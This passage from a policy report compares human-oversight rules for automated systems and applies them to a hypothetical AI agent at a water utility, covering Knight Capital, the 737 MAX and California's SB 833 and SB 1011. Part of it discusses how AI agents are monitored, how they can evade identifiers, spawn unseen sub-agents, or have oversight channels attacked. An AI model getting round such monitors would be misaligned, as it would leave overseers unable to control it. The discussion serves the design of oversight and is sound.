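Two more points in the briefing would be useful in a contract for an AI agent. A firm that outsources its algorithms should keep access to information about how they work and perform, and should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The trading rules also still apply when a person authorises each order, because a computer has determined the order's price, timing or size. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, where an employee's approval may take a decision outside the article. The stricter position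 matters more because AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders in the preceding days, but had missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but had left in the code. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on.

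Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. The router generated millions of smaller orders from 212 customer orders and traded more than 397 million shares.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the fault, which referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm's main tool for watching its positions relied on a person to notice a problem. It generated no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits for those positions.

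When staff did intervene, they suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

A five-second alert rule would not have been enough by itself, because the emails arrived early. The rule would also have had to require that a named person acknowledge an alert before trading started, that positions be displayed beside their limits, and that a hard limit automatically cut off new orders. The power to cancel unexecuted orders in the later EU regulation would have helped little while the router kept sending more.

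The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, ten minutes of diagnosis would have cost about $100 million, so staff needed a way to stop the router before they understood what was wrong with it.

### Aircraft

An autopilot has modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate, and a pilot who mistakes one for another can misjudge what the aircraft will do next. The US regulation *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires manufacturers of large aircraft to indicate "the current mode of operation, including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". An armed mode is set to take over later, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. In a reversion, the system drops back from one mode to another.

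The section then states, "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." The switch shows the mode the pilot selected, but the autopilot may have changed mode since. The utility's equivalent would be a "release cancelled" light that came on when the operator pressed the button, whether or not the valve had closed.

Pilots must also be able to take over quickly. Each control wheel must have a button that disconnects the autopilot, and disconnecting it may normally disturb the flight path only slightly. Both pilots must then get a visual and an audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. Pushing against the controls instead of pressing the button must not create a hazard. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly provides for a stop "in a safe state", but the aircraft rule also specifies where the button must be and limits what may happen after someone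 presses it.

A separate rule, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), divides cockpit alerts by urgency:

- A warning is for a condition that the crew must notice and respond to immediately. Its colour is red.
- A caution is for a condition that they must notice immediately but can respond to later. It is amber or yellow.
- An advisory is for a condition that they need to know about and may have to respond to later. It can be any colour except red or green.

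Warnings and cautions must use at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. An alert has to help the crew identify the problem and "determine the appropriate actions, if any", and must disappear when the problem does. Designers must prevent unnecessary alerts. They must also provide a way to silence a faulty alert, but not one so handy that pilots could use it by "habitual reflexive action". At the utility, a tank release would presumably be a warning and most pump changes would produce no alert at all. (The process industries have guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle, which a later section covers.)

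The eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* is the broadest of the three aircraft rules. It requires the company seeking approval to show that trained pilots can safely do their tasks using each piece of equipment "individually and in combination with other such systems". Information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and accessible in a way that suits its urgency. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the purpose is to minimise crew errors that result from design.

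None of these rules specifies a time in seconds. A manufacturer has to work out how quickly each condition becomes dangerous and then convince the regulator that the crew can respond in time. This suits an aircraft, where a stall needs a much faster response than a failed reading light, but the result depends on whether the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots are right.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

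Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that sensor gave false readings.

Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The crew therefore had no name for what was happening and no mode indication to look for. The software included an alert that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a development error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought.

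The pilots did receive other alerts. A control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail unexpectedly, but had not simulated the false sensor reading and all the alerts it would set off. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault was therefore based on a cockpit with far fewer alerts.

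The pilots' ability to intervene was also uncertain. They could disconnect the electric motor that moved the tail. The crew of an earlier Lion Air flight on the same aircraft had done so and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also disconnected it, but then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed, and the first officer reported that it wasn't working. The motor was later reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

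A duty to show only autopilot modes would probably not have covered MCAS, which operated while the pilots were flying by hand. A rule would have had to cover any automatic function able to move the controls, whatever the manufacturer called it. It would also have had to require Boeing to tell pilots that MCAS existed, indicate when it was acting, and make the sensor alert standard equipment. Tests would have had to put ordinary airline pilots in front of the complete set of alerts, then have them use the manual control at speeds they might reach in flight.

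The rules already covered some of this. Section 25.1302 requires equipment to work safely in combination, but it dates from 2013, after Boeing had applied to certify the MAX, and applicants normally work to the rules in force when they apply. The FAA also accepted that parts of the 2011 alerting rule would be impractical to meet on a derivative of a much older aircraft. If a visibility clause exempts existing systems, suppliers will therefore probably keep building on those systems for a long time. The AI Act's treatment of unchanged designs might also encourage this.

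### AI in the cockpit

European aviation regulators are working out how such rules should apply to AI. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, described its approach in a September paper for other countries' regulators (EASA, 2026). The approach sorts AI by how much the person still does. At Level 0, the AI handles information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

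The water agent would span two of these levels. Its twelve hard-to-reverse actions resemble Level 2, because the operator can stop each one. The other 588 are closer to Level 3, because they happen too fast for her to review. A utility that described the whole agent as "under human oversight" would hide that difference.

EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An explanation should fit the operational context, so a pilot during an approach may need a short phrase, while an engineer on the ground needs a report.

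The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far issued guidance and proposals on AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a draft of its next concept paper. EASA says the draft extends to operations where the person is remote or absent, so a cockpit alert would be of little use.

### Automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake for themselves on motorway-type roads. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. An active system "performs the driving task instead of the driver", according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page. The driver can therefore stop watching the road but cannot sleep, because the car has to check that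 she remains available.

When the system needs her back, it issues a transition demand, a signal to take over. The signal must intensify within four seconds if she doesn't respond. The car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before it begins an emergency procedure, in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. It can begin sooner after a severe failure. Lexploria, a legal research service that reproduces the regulation's introduction, describes this ability to stop as part of a safe handover. The ten seconds give her time to look up and understand the traffic. (Whether they are enough is a question for the studies of takeover time in a later section.)

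If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the regulation also requires that screen to switch off as soon as the transition demand begins, according to the text published by UNECE, the UN body that administers the regulation. The car can't switch off her phone, however. A visibility clause could similarly require the system to clear the other windows of an operator with several jobs when an urgent release appears.

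UNECE's draft regulation on automated driving systems, developed for adoption in 2026, extends to vehicles in which nobody may be ready to drive. It would require the manufacturer to document a case that the system is safe, run a safety management system and monitor vehicles in service. For a car with no driver, the main safeguard would be evidence gathered before and after each journey rather than a live display.

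### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier track with each change, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

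The system identified a collision that needed hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and the system did not alert the operator during that second. An audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less time than a person takes to react to a sound. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control.

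The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of operators. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Regulation 157's ten seconds wouldn't have fitted this case, because the system itself had only 5.6 seconds. A rule for hazards that arise this quickly would have had to require automatic braking, with the human as a backup. It could also have required an alert when the system couldn't consistently classify an object, but that might have produced alerts all day on a city street. It would have been more practical to require a check that the operator was watching, and to require the car to stop when she wasn't. Uber had cameras recording her, but nothing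 on board used them to intervene.

The utility's 90 seconds are much longer than Uber's last fifth of a second, but they would help no more if the operator were looking at her phone and the agent went ahead anyway.

### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets the department's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To help operators make informed decisions, the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

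The list is short and sets no deadline. "Status" could mean a full account of what the weapon has identified as a target, or just a green light showing that it is working. The directive partly makes up for this with senior reviews before development and fielding, and with realistic testing, which let the department assess a particular display for a particular mission.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. The directive also defines a class of operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's defence against incoming missiles might belong to this class. The missiles may arrive too fast for the operator to approve each shot, but she can stop the system if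 it starts firing at the wrong thing.

"Appropriate" has much the same weakness here as in Article 14 of the AI Act. Supporters of the wording can fairly argue that the right level of human judgment differs between a missile defence system and a drone that searches for vehicles, but a military buyer could still put a figure for each weapon in the contract.

### Clinical software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from US regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. Other conditions exclude, for example, software that analyses medical images.

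A program that recommends a lower dose of a drug might meet the condition by showing the patient's kidney results, the guideline it applied and any missing data, in terms the doctor understands. She could then work out the same dose herself or see why she disagreed, which a score of 87% alone would not let her do.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in its 2022 guidance that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions would generally fail this test. In an emergency, a doctor may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation, however much information the software displays. The FDA's January 2026 revision was more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

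This test is attractive for a visibility clause because it depends on what the person can do with the display. It also gives suppliers a commercial reason to show the basis for their software's output, since failing the test can bring the software under device regulation. Its weakness is that a doctor who can review the basis may not do so on a busy day. The law considers what the software enables and what its maker intends, and doesn't require anyone to measure how often doctors review the basis.

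### The live-view rules compared

| Field | Who sees | What | How soon | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading (EU) | Trader in charge and independent risk staff | Signs of disorderly trading | Alert within five seconds of the event | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders, or withdraw from the market |
| Large aircraft (US) | Flight crew | Current and armed modes, mode changes, and abnormal conditions by urgency | Timely, with no figure in seconds | Disconnect the autopilot or push against it |
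| Automated lane keeping (UN) | Driver | A signal to take over | Normally at least ten seconds before the car begins its emergency stop | Take over; otherwise the car stops |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | Trained operator | System status | No figure | Switch functions on or off; with supervised weapons, end an engagement |
| Clinical decision software (US) | Health professional | The basis of a recommendation | Early enough to review it before relying on it | Reject the recommendation |

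### What carries over to AI agents

The trading rule's deadline is the easiest provision to apply in other sectors, because it specifies an event, a time limit and a result that anyone can measure with a clock. The utility could require each of the twelve actions to appear on the screen within five seconds of the agent's decision, even at double the normal load. It would have to start the 90 seconds when the announcement appeared, because otherwise any delay would reduce the operator's time.

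Aircraft rules are a good model for the display. A planned release is much like an armed mode, because it is set to happen but has not started. The screen could show whether each release was announced, stopped, under way or complete, using the valve's sensor to determine the last two.

Drafters should also follow these rules in specifying what the system does when the person doesn't respond. A car under Regulation 157 stops, and a weapon that can't keep to its instructions must end the engagement or seek new instructions. The water agent empties the tank by default, but the utility could have it hold the water instead wherever a release can safely wait.

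Rules that depend on a list of known behaviours are harder to apply to AI agents. Engineers can name every mode of an autopilot, and a trading firm can say in advance what a runaway algorithm looks like, but an AI agent may reach its goal through steps that no designer has listed. EASA notes in its 2026 paper that engineers may find it hard to write requirements that fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, as they can for conventional software. A screen therefore can't show the agent's reasoning as a short set of modes, but it can show the agent's actions that way if the utility limits the agent to a fixed set of commands, such as "open valve" and "change dose".

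Even then, a harmful command may look normal. Disorderly trading tends to leave signs in prices and order counts that software can check, but a release from the wrong tank may have the same size, speed and format as one from the right tank. An alert based on unusual numbers would miss it, so the operator needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

Overseers' training also differs. Airline pilots train on a particular type of aircraft and return regularly to a simulator to practise failures that most of them will never meet in flight. An employee who supervises an office agent may have had an hour's video course. Regulation 157 relies on ordinary drivers only to take the wheel when the car signals, on a road where stopping is usually possible. A drafter writing for untrained overseers should probably do something similar and give them one simple decision with a safe default. Overseers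 would need training like that of pilots to use a similarly rich display.

Finally, all these rules assume that the task has known limits. A trading firm can cancel its orders because it knows which venues it sent them to, and an automated car stays on a particular kind of road. An agent with access to email, purchasing accounts and other companies' software can start something that continues after the agent has stopped. If the water agent had ordered a chemical delivery, the operator's stop button wouldn't cancel it. The inventory that *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends should therefore record, for each system the agent can reach, whether stopping the agent also stops what it has started there, or whether somebody else can cancel it.

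## Which systems are covered, who must see, and what may be withheld

California's SB 833 would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions in advance. The state Senate passed it with no votes against, but an Assembly committee stopped it in August 2026. A later bill on electricity and gas companies, SB 1011, also failed. Both bills are useful to drafters, who face the same choices about which systems to cover and whom to make responsible.

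### California's SB 833

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. He soon replaced the proposed ban with a requirement for human supervision. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), applied to any state agency that used AI to "operate, manage, oversee, or control access to" critical infrastructure. The agency had to ensure that a human monitored the system's operations "in real time" and reviewed and approved "any plan or action" before execution. It also had to designate at least one employee to run this oversight and, every year, take training and assess the system.

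If the designated employee determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically. It would still have to monitor them in real time. The bill did not define "substantially disruptive", set an interval for the reviews, or require anyone outside the agency to confirm the employee's judgement.

Suppose a state agency ran the water agent. Approving all 600 actions an hour would disrupt it. Because the exception applied to the whole system, the agency could then also drop approval for the twelve hard-to-reverse actions, even though approving only those would be manageable. The operator would still watch the agent, but the bill gave her no express power to stop an action. An exception that applied to individual actions would have kept approval for those twelve, where it was most useful.

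An earlier version exempted an existing automated system from both monitoring and approval, but only if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised the system. The July 2025 amendments therefore kept the monitoring requirement in more cases but made approval easier to avoid.

They also removed an incident-reporting scheme. Organisations would have had between four hours and 14 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and each report would have had to describe the state of human oversight at the time and how well it had worked. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the reports would give the state trade secrets that attackers might then obtain. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), McNerney dropped the scheme because of concerns that included conflicts with other bills. Without the scheme, California would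 have required human monitoring across its infrastructure while collecting little evidence from real incidents about whether the monitoring caught problems.

The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 3 June 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025), and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0 in July. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose staff analysis, *SB 833* (2025), estimated that it could cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six more staff and about $4.6 million in the first year.

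A year later the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, and its results, *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), give no reason. These were the session's last suspense file hearings, and the *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, called the bills that did not advance "effectively dead". The bill still required agencies to comply by 1 July 2026, six weeks before the hearing.

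SB 833 would have left agencies to guess how current "real time" had to be, what the person had to see, and how many systems one person could watch. Its definition of critical infrastructure covered assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating, "but not unintended use", although the wording proposed in committee had expressly included unintended use. The listed sectors included water, but only state agencies had duties, so a private water company would have had none.

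### SB 1011

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered private companies, but only those supplying electricity and gas. It directed the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates them, to adopt standards by January 2028 for their use of AI, including requirements for human review and approval. The bill itself contained no live-monitoring duty like the one in SB 833.

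An earlier version, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces alongside the later wording, set four conditions for reviewers. They needed relevant expertise, as well as enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the AI's output. They had to be able to reject the output without suffering for it. Finally, no workflow or performance target could make rejection "functionally impractical". A water utility that rewarded its operator for keeping the agent running without interruption would fail the last condition.

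The Senate removed these conditions in May 2026. The commission would instead have had to write its own requirements for AI that was "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". The bill did not define any of those terms.

Opponents argued that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), also complained that the bill's definition of AI would cover decades-old utility software, such as systems for managing outages and controlling power plants. That objection is fair, but old control systems can also act too fast for anyone to follow, and a drafter might want to cover them deliberately. At McNerney's request, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 28 May, and LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no vote by the full Senate.

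### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The Californian bills assumed that an organisation knows which AI it is running and needs someone to watch it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) first considers how outsiders would know that an agent was acting at all. It defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, which is broader than this report's definition and includes records that people read long afterwards. The paper assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

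An agent identifier is a mark attached to what the agent produces, such as a watermark in an image or a line of data in a request to another company's software. It can show only that some agent was involved, or it can point to a particular agent and its "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the organisations responsible for it. If the water agent placed an order for chlorine, the supplier could see that software had placed it and whom to call about it. But identifiers are easy to evade, because people can strip out watermarks and an agent can use a website as a human customer would.

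Chan and colleagues describe real-time monitoring as mostly done by software, which compares an agent's activity with rules. It can flag an action, block it, or pause it until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The software has to respond immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool or a spending cap. It would probably not detect that the water agent had picked the wrong tank. But it could combine information about several agents to detect, for instance, that many of them are moving data at once and together overloading a server.

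Chan and colleagues point out that activity logs may have to outlast the agent, because its effects can be slow to appear and a user can start a second agent with the first one's memory. An agent can also start other agents to do parts of its work, and no reliable method exists for detecting when it has.

The company that runs the agent as a service, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer, would hold most of this information, since it can already see everything that goes in and out. At the utility, the deployer would be the provider if the provider hosted the agent on its own servers. The chlorine supplier would see only the requests it received. If someone ran an agent on their own equipment, the supplier could refuse to deal with the agent unless it carried an identifier. The owners of large data centres could also ask big customers for proof of monitoring. Chan and colleagues worry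 about this last idea because a handful of firms dominate that market, and watching their customers would amount to watching much of society.

Legal requirements are most developed for logging. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of logging from December 2027. EU trading firms must already be able to identify which algorithm sent an order, which is a narrow form of identifier requirement. SB 833 would have made live monitoring a general duty for one state's agencies.

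Chan and colleagues expressly do not call for immediate implementation. They leave open which agents are risky enough to need each measure, how long to keep logs, and when to make the measures compulsory. They also leave the details of human review to other work. A contract that copied their monitoring proposal could therefore result in excellent automatic flags without naming anyone to read them.

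### What the clause should cover

SB 833 and SB 1011 both decided coverage mainly by sector. This is simple to apply because a water company knows it is in the water sector, and often a regulator already knows the industry. But each sector also uses a lot of harmless software. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes how the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant uses generative AI to search its files when staff prepare federal paperwork. Having someone watch those searches in real time would not make anyone safer. SB 833 dealt with part of this problem by covering only AI used to run, oversee or control access to infrastructure, though the bill's words "manage" and "oversee" can be read broadly.

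Defining coverage by possible harm concentrates effort on the most dangerous systems, whatever the industry. But somebody has to assess the harm in advance, usually the organisation that a high rating would burden. California's technology department, for example, asked 204 public bodies whether they used "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning ones that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. All 198 that replied said no. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with how widely the agencies use AI.

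Numerical thresholds make such answers easier to check. SB 833's discarded reporting scheme would have covered incidents such as a loss above $50,000, a compromise of more than 100 people's sensitive data, or a significant disruption lasting over an hour. Those thresholds would have applied after an incident, but a drafter could use them in advance by asking whether a single action by the system could plausibly cause one of these results, although the answer would still be an estimate.

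Reversibility is the best criterion for deciding which actions need a live view. A log will usually do for actions that people can easily undo the next morning, but somebody has to see an irreversible action before it happens. Engineers can also agree on reversibility more easily than on estimates of harm, because they know what undoing an action would involve, such as refilling a tank.

Reversibility is also an imperfect test. An email can't be unsent, but most emails don't matter. More seriously, the effects of reversible actions can add up. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for years, where a bias might become apparent only across many appointments. An employer could reconsider any one of them, but would have little reason to. Whether people can undo an action may also change over time, since a release of water that is merely wasteful in a wet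 spring could leave a town short in a drought.

Other laws cover a type of decision. SB 947, also by McNerney, would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers. The Legislature passed it in 2026, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The governor had vetoed an earlier McNerney bill on automated employment decisions, so a drafter should check whether this one became law. Naming the decision works well for dismissals, which everyone recognises whichever software recommends them, but less well for an agent that can combine its tools in ways nobody has named.

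Defining coverage by what a system can do to the outside world is safer than defining it by the term "AI agent", because a supplier can always argue that its product is not an agent. California considered a legal definition of the term in SB 1106. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced one definition with another, and the appropriations committee later held the bill on the same day as SB 833.

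These criteria work best together. Sector or function can determine which organisations have duties, and a harm threshold can exclude trivial systems. Reversibility then determines which actions need a live announcement or a hold. The clause should also cover any agents the system starts. Otherwise the water agent could hand a release to a second agent that nobody had agreed to watch.

### What the human is there to do

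SB 833's requirement for "a human" does not settle what role that person should play. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 paper by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, distinguishes nine roles. At the utility, they might look like this.

- Corrective: the operator stops a release from the wrong tank.
- Resilience: an engineer runs the pumps by hand when the agent fails.
- Justificatory: a manager gives reasons for cutting pressure in one district, so that people can accept the decision as legitimate.
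- Dignitary: an employee listens to a household before the utility cuts off its supply, because people should not have such things done to them by software alone.
- Accountability: someone bears the liability or the blame.
- Stand-in: a person's presence serves as proof that somebody has taken human values into account.
- Friction: a required approval slows the agent down.
- Warm body: the utility keeps a person in the job so that the job continues to exist.
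- Interface: a call handler helps customers deal with the system.

Only the corrective and resilience roles clearly require a live view. Adding friction requires a hold on the agent's actions, which would slow the agent even if the overseer's screen were poor. A manager who gives reasons for decisions needs a good record, but doesn't need it in real time. A person who is there to take the blame needs no screen, so a clause that names an overseer without specifying her role can do little except make her liable.

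One bill can easily give human operators several roles. SB 1011, which unions sponsored, was meant to have staff catch dangerous outputs and to stop AI from displacing employees whom the utilities needed. Both aims are legitimate, but a utility could satisfy the second by keeping an operator at her desk with nothing useful on the screen. The clause should say that the operator's role is corrective and specify what she must be given to perform it.

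### Who gets a live view

The operator clearly needs real-time visibility because only she can look at the screen, recognise a bad release and stop it within 90 seconds. A duty engineer with the same view could advise her or take over if she fell ill.

An affected person can rarely do this. A household shown the agent's live feed couldn't judge whether tank four ought to be emptying. A short warning that its supply was about to fail would help, because it would have time to fill a few bottles. Live access is more useful when the affected person knows something the overseer doesn't and has time to say so. A courier facing suspension for a missed delivery may know that the customer gave the wrong address. Even then, she needs notice of the pending decision and someone to reply to, and would gain little from watching the software work.

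The provider is best at diagnosing faults, and may see the same fault at several utilities before any one of them recognises it. It also has an incentive to blame someone else. A live feed of technical errors would let it help, so long as the utility keeps its own copy of the record. The contract should say whether the provider may only watch the agent or may also change it remotely, because an operator who stops a release needs to know that nobody elsewhere will restart it.

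Auditors mostly need complete records, and a live view adds little to those. Sitting in the control room during an ordinary shift could show them things the records miss. The log may show that the operator pressed "acknowledge" twelve times an hour, while the auditor sees that the operator was on the telephone for half of those presses. A single visit is limited evidence, though, because people behave better when an auditor is in the room.

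A right to connect during an emergency, together with prompt access to the logs, would probably be more useful to regulators than the permanent live feed they often ask for. A regulator with 200 utilities would receive 120,000 actions an hour if each ran an agent as busy as this one, and nobody would read them. A utility that had caused a disaster could also point out that the regulator had been watching and hadn't objected. Regulators usually work on a slower timescale. California's electricity and gas utilities must report certain serious incidents within two working hours, or four outside working hours, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

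### Grounds for withholding

A live view can expose customers' private lives, how the provider's product works, the network's weak points, and the working habits of the people watching. Each is a reason to withhold some information from some viewers, but not to withhold everything from everyone. A clause should require anyone who withholds information on one of these grounds to specify what they are withholding and from whom.

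**Personal data.** Chan and colleagues observe that as agents take over people's tasks, information about an agent becomes much the same as information about its user. Even water data can show that a house is probably empty, if it uses none for a week. The usual remedy is redaction. The operator's screen could show a district instead of addresses without making her any worse at stopping a release. But redaction can remove important information, such as that a patient in the district depends on home dialysis. An anonymous marker for medical need would solve that. Redacting by hand would use up the 90 seconds, so the utility has to decide beforehand which fields to hide.

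It also helps to treat monitoring and storage separately, because people can monitor a system without storing what they see. A filter on a messaging service, for example, can delete an abusive message without saving a copy. Storing nothing protects privacy, but investigators then can't use the feed to reconstruct an accident. A record of the utility's twelve hard-to-reverse actions an hour is worth keeping, but the utility may not need to keep every household meter reading the agent consulted.

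**Trade secrets.** A detailed display often wouldn't reveal how the provider's agent works. "Release tank four to the river in 90 seconds" discloses nothing about the model, and neither does the sensor reading that prompted it. The provider may have a stronger objection to showing the agent's instructions, code or model weights, but an operator couldn't use those in 90 seconds. When an affected person wants disputed material, EU law already requires that it go to an authority or court to weigh the competing interests, as the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22.

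A law can also make secrecy from the public the default. SB 833 required agencies to send a summary of each yearly assessment to the state's technology department, and the amendments set out by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have exempted every summary from California's public records law. There are good reasons to withhold a list of vulnerabilities in a dam, but the exemption would also have covered a summary that recorded only whether the agency had complied. The final text left out the exemption. It barred only the Office of Emergency Services from disclosing records, and only where other law already protected them or the public interest clearly favoured secrecy.

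**Security of the channel.** A feed that shows which tanks are low and which valves are about to open would be useful to a saboteur. The monitoring arrangement can also be a target. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the methods of computer security to human oversight and considers attacks on the AI system, on its communication with the overseers, and on the overseers themselves. An attacker who altered the operator's display could mislead her however good her judgement was, and one who could trigger her stop button could interrupt the dosing of a city's water.

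As in other control systems, the utility can verify who is connecting, protect data in transit, give outside viewers a read-only feed, and train staff to recognise deception. Each extra viewer adds another account to protect. Precautions also cause delays, and an operator who had to log in again for every announcement might lose a third of the time she has to respond. The utility should therefore put the strictest checks at the start of the shift and on remote access, and keep the stop button within easy reach of a person already in the room.

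**Monitoring the operator.** The utility has to monitor the operator to know whether she is watching. It might record how quickly she acknowledges each announcement, how often she stops the agent, or where she is looking. The Uber crash suggests that some of this monitoring is necessary. But the same data would let a manager rank operators by how rarely they interrupt the agent, and an operator who knew that would have a reason to let doubtful releases through.

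One remedy is to limit what the employer can do with the data. When nobody is at the desk, an alarm could sound without showing a manager who was missing, and the utility could review response times by shift rather than by name. It would open an individual's record only after an incident or at her request. The drawback is that a manager may not discover which operator needs more training. The Platform Work Directive instead protects overseers from punishment when they override the system, and a contract can do the same.

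### Tiered access and its costs

Redaction and limits on use both lead towards tiered access, in which different people see different amounts. Chan and colleagues vary both the level of detail and the range of records a viewer can see. The viewer may get totals, records with identities removed, or records that identify people. Separately, she may get every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records she has given a strong reason to see. An auditor could thus see records of all the water agent's releases for a year with customers' names removed.

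Somebody has to administer the tiers, and a dispute about access can last for months. Tiers also tend to leave the people with the least power on the lowest one. A household that receives only monthly totals can't tell whether the agent favours another district.

Giving access only to an authority is the most restrictive arrangement. It keeps secrets out of circulation while letting someone independent check them. It works only if the authority has staff who can read the records and the utility's opponents have some reason to trust it. The objection that California's utilities commission wasn't equipped to regulate AI would be stronger if nobody else could see the records. Authority-only access is also far too slow to replace the operator's view, so a clause should never let a provider satisfy its duty to the operator by filing the information with a regulator.

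### The water utility's choices

Neither California bill would have covered the water agent if a private company ran it, because SB 833 applied to state agencies and SB 1011 to electricity and gas. The utility would have to write its requirement into the contract with the provider.

It could cover every action by the agent, or by any agent it starts, that changes a pump, valve or chemical dose or commits the utility to a purchase. The utility's engineers would then keep a list of the actions that are hard to reverse. At present these account for twelve of the 600 an hour. Any action not yet on either side of the list would count as hard to reverse until an engineer had classified it, which protects the utility when the provider adds a new function. The other 588 would not appear one by one. The operator would see running totals for each district instead. (How much of this a single operator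 can follow is a matter for a later section.)

| Viewer | Live | Later | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Each of the twelve hard-to-reverse actions, district totals, and markers for medical need | Log of her own shift | Customers' names; the provider's code and model weights |
| Duty engineer | The same display, with technical faults | Full log | Customers' names, unless a repair requires them |
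| Provider | Technical faults only | Log extracts needed to diagnose a fault | Customer data and the wider network plan |
| Auditor | The control room, during visits | Full log with identities removed | Identities, unless an incident makes them necessary |
| Regulator | Read-only view during an emergency | Any record on request, including disputed trade secrets | Nothing relevant to its duties |
| Household | A warning when its supply is likely to fail | An explanation of the failure | The live state of the network |

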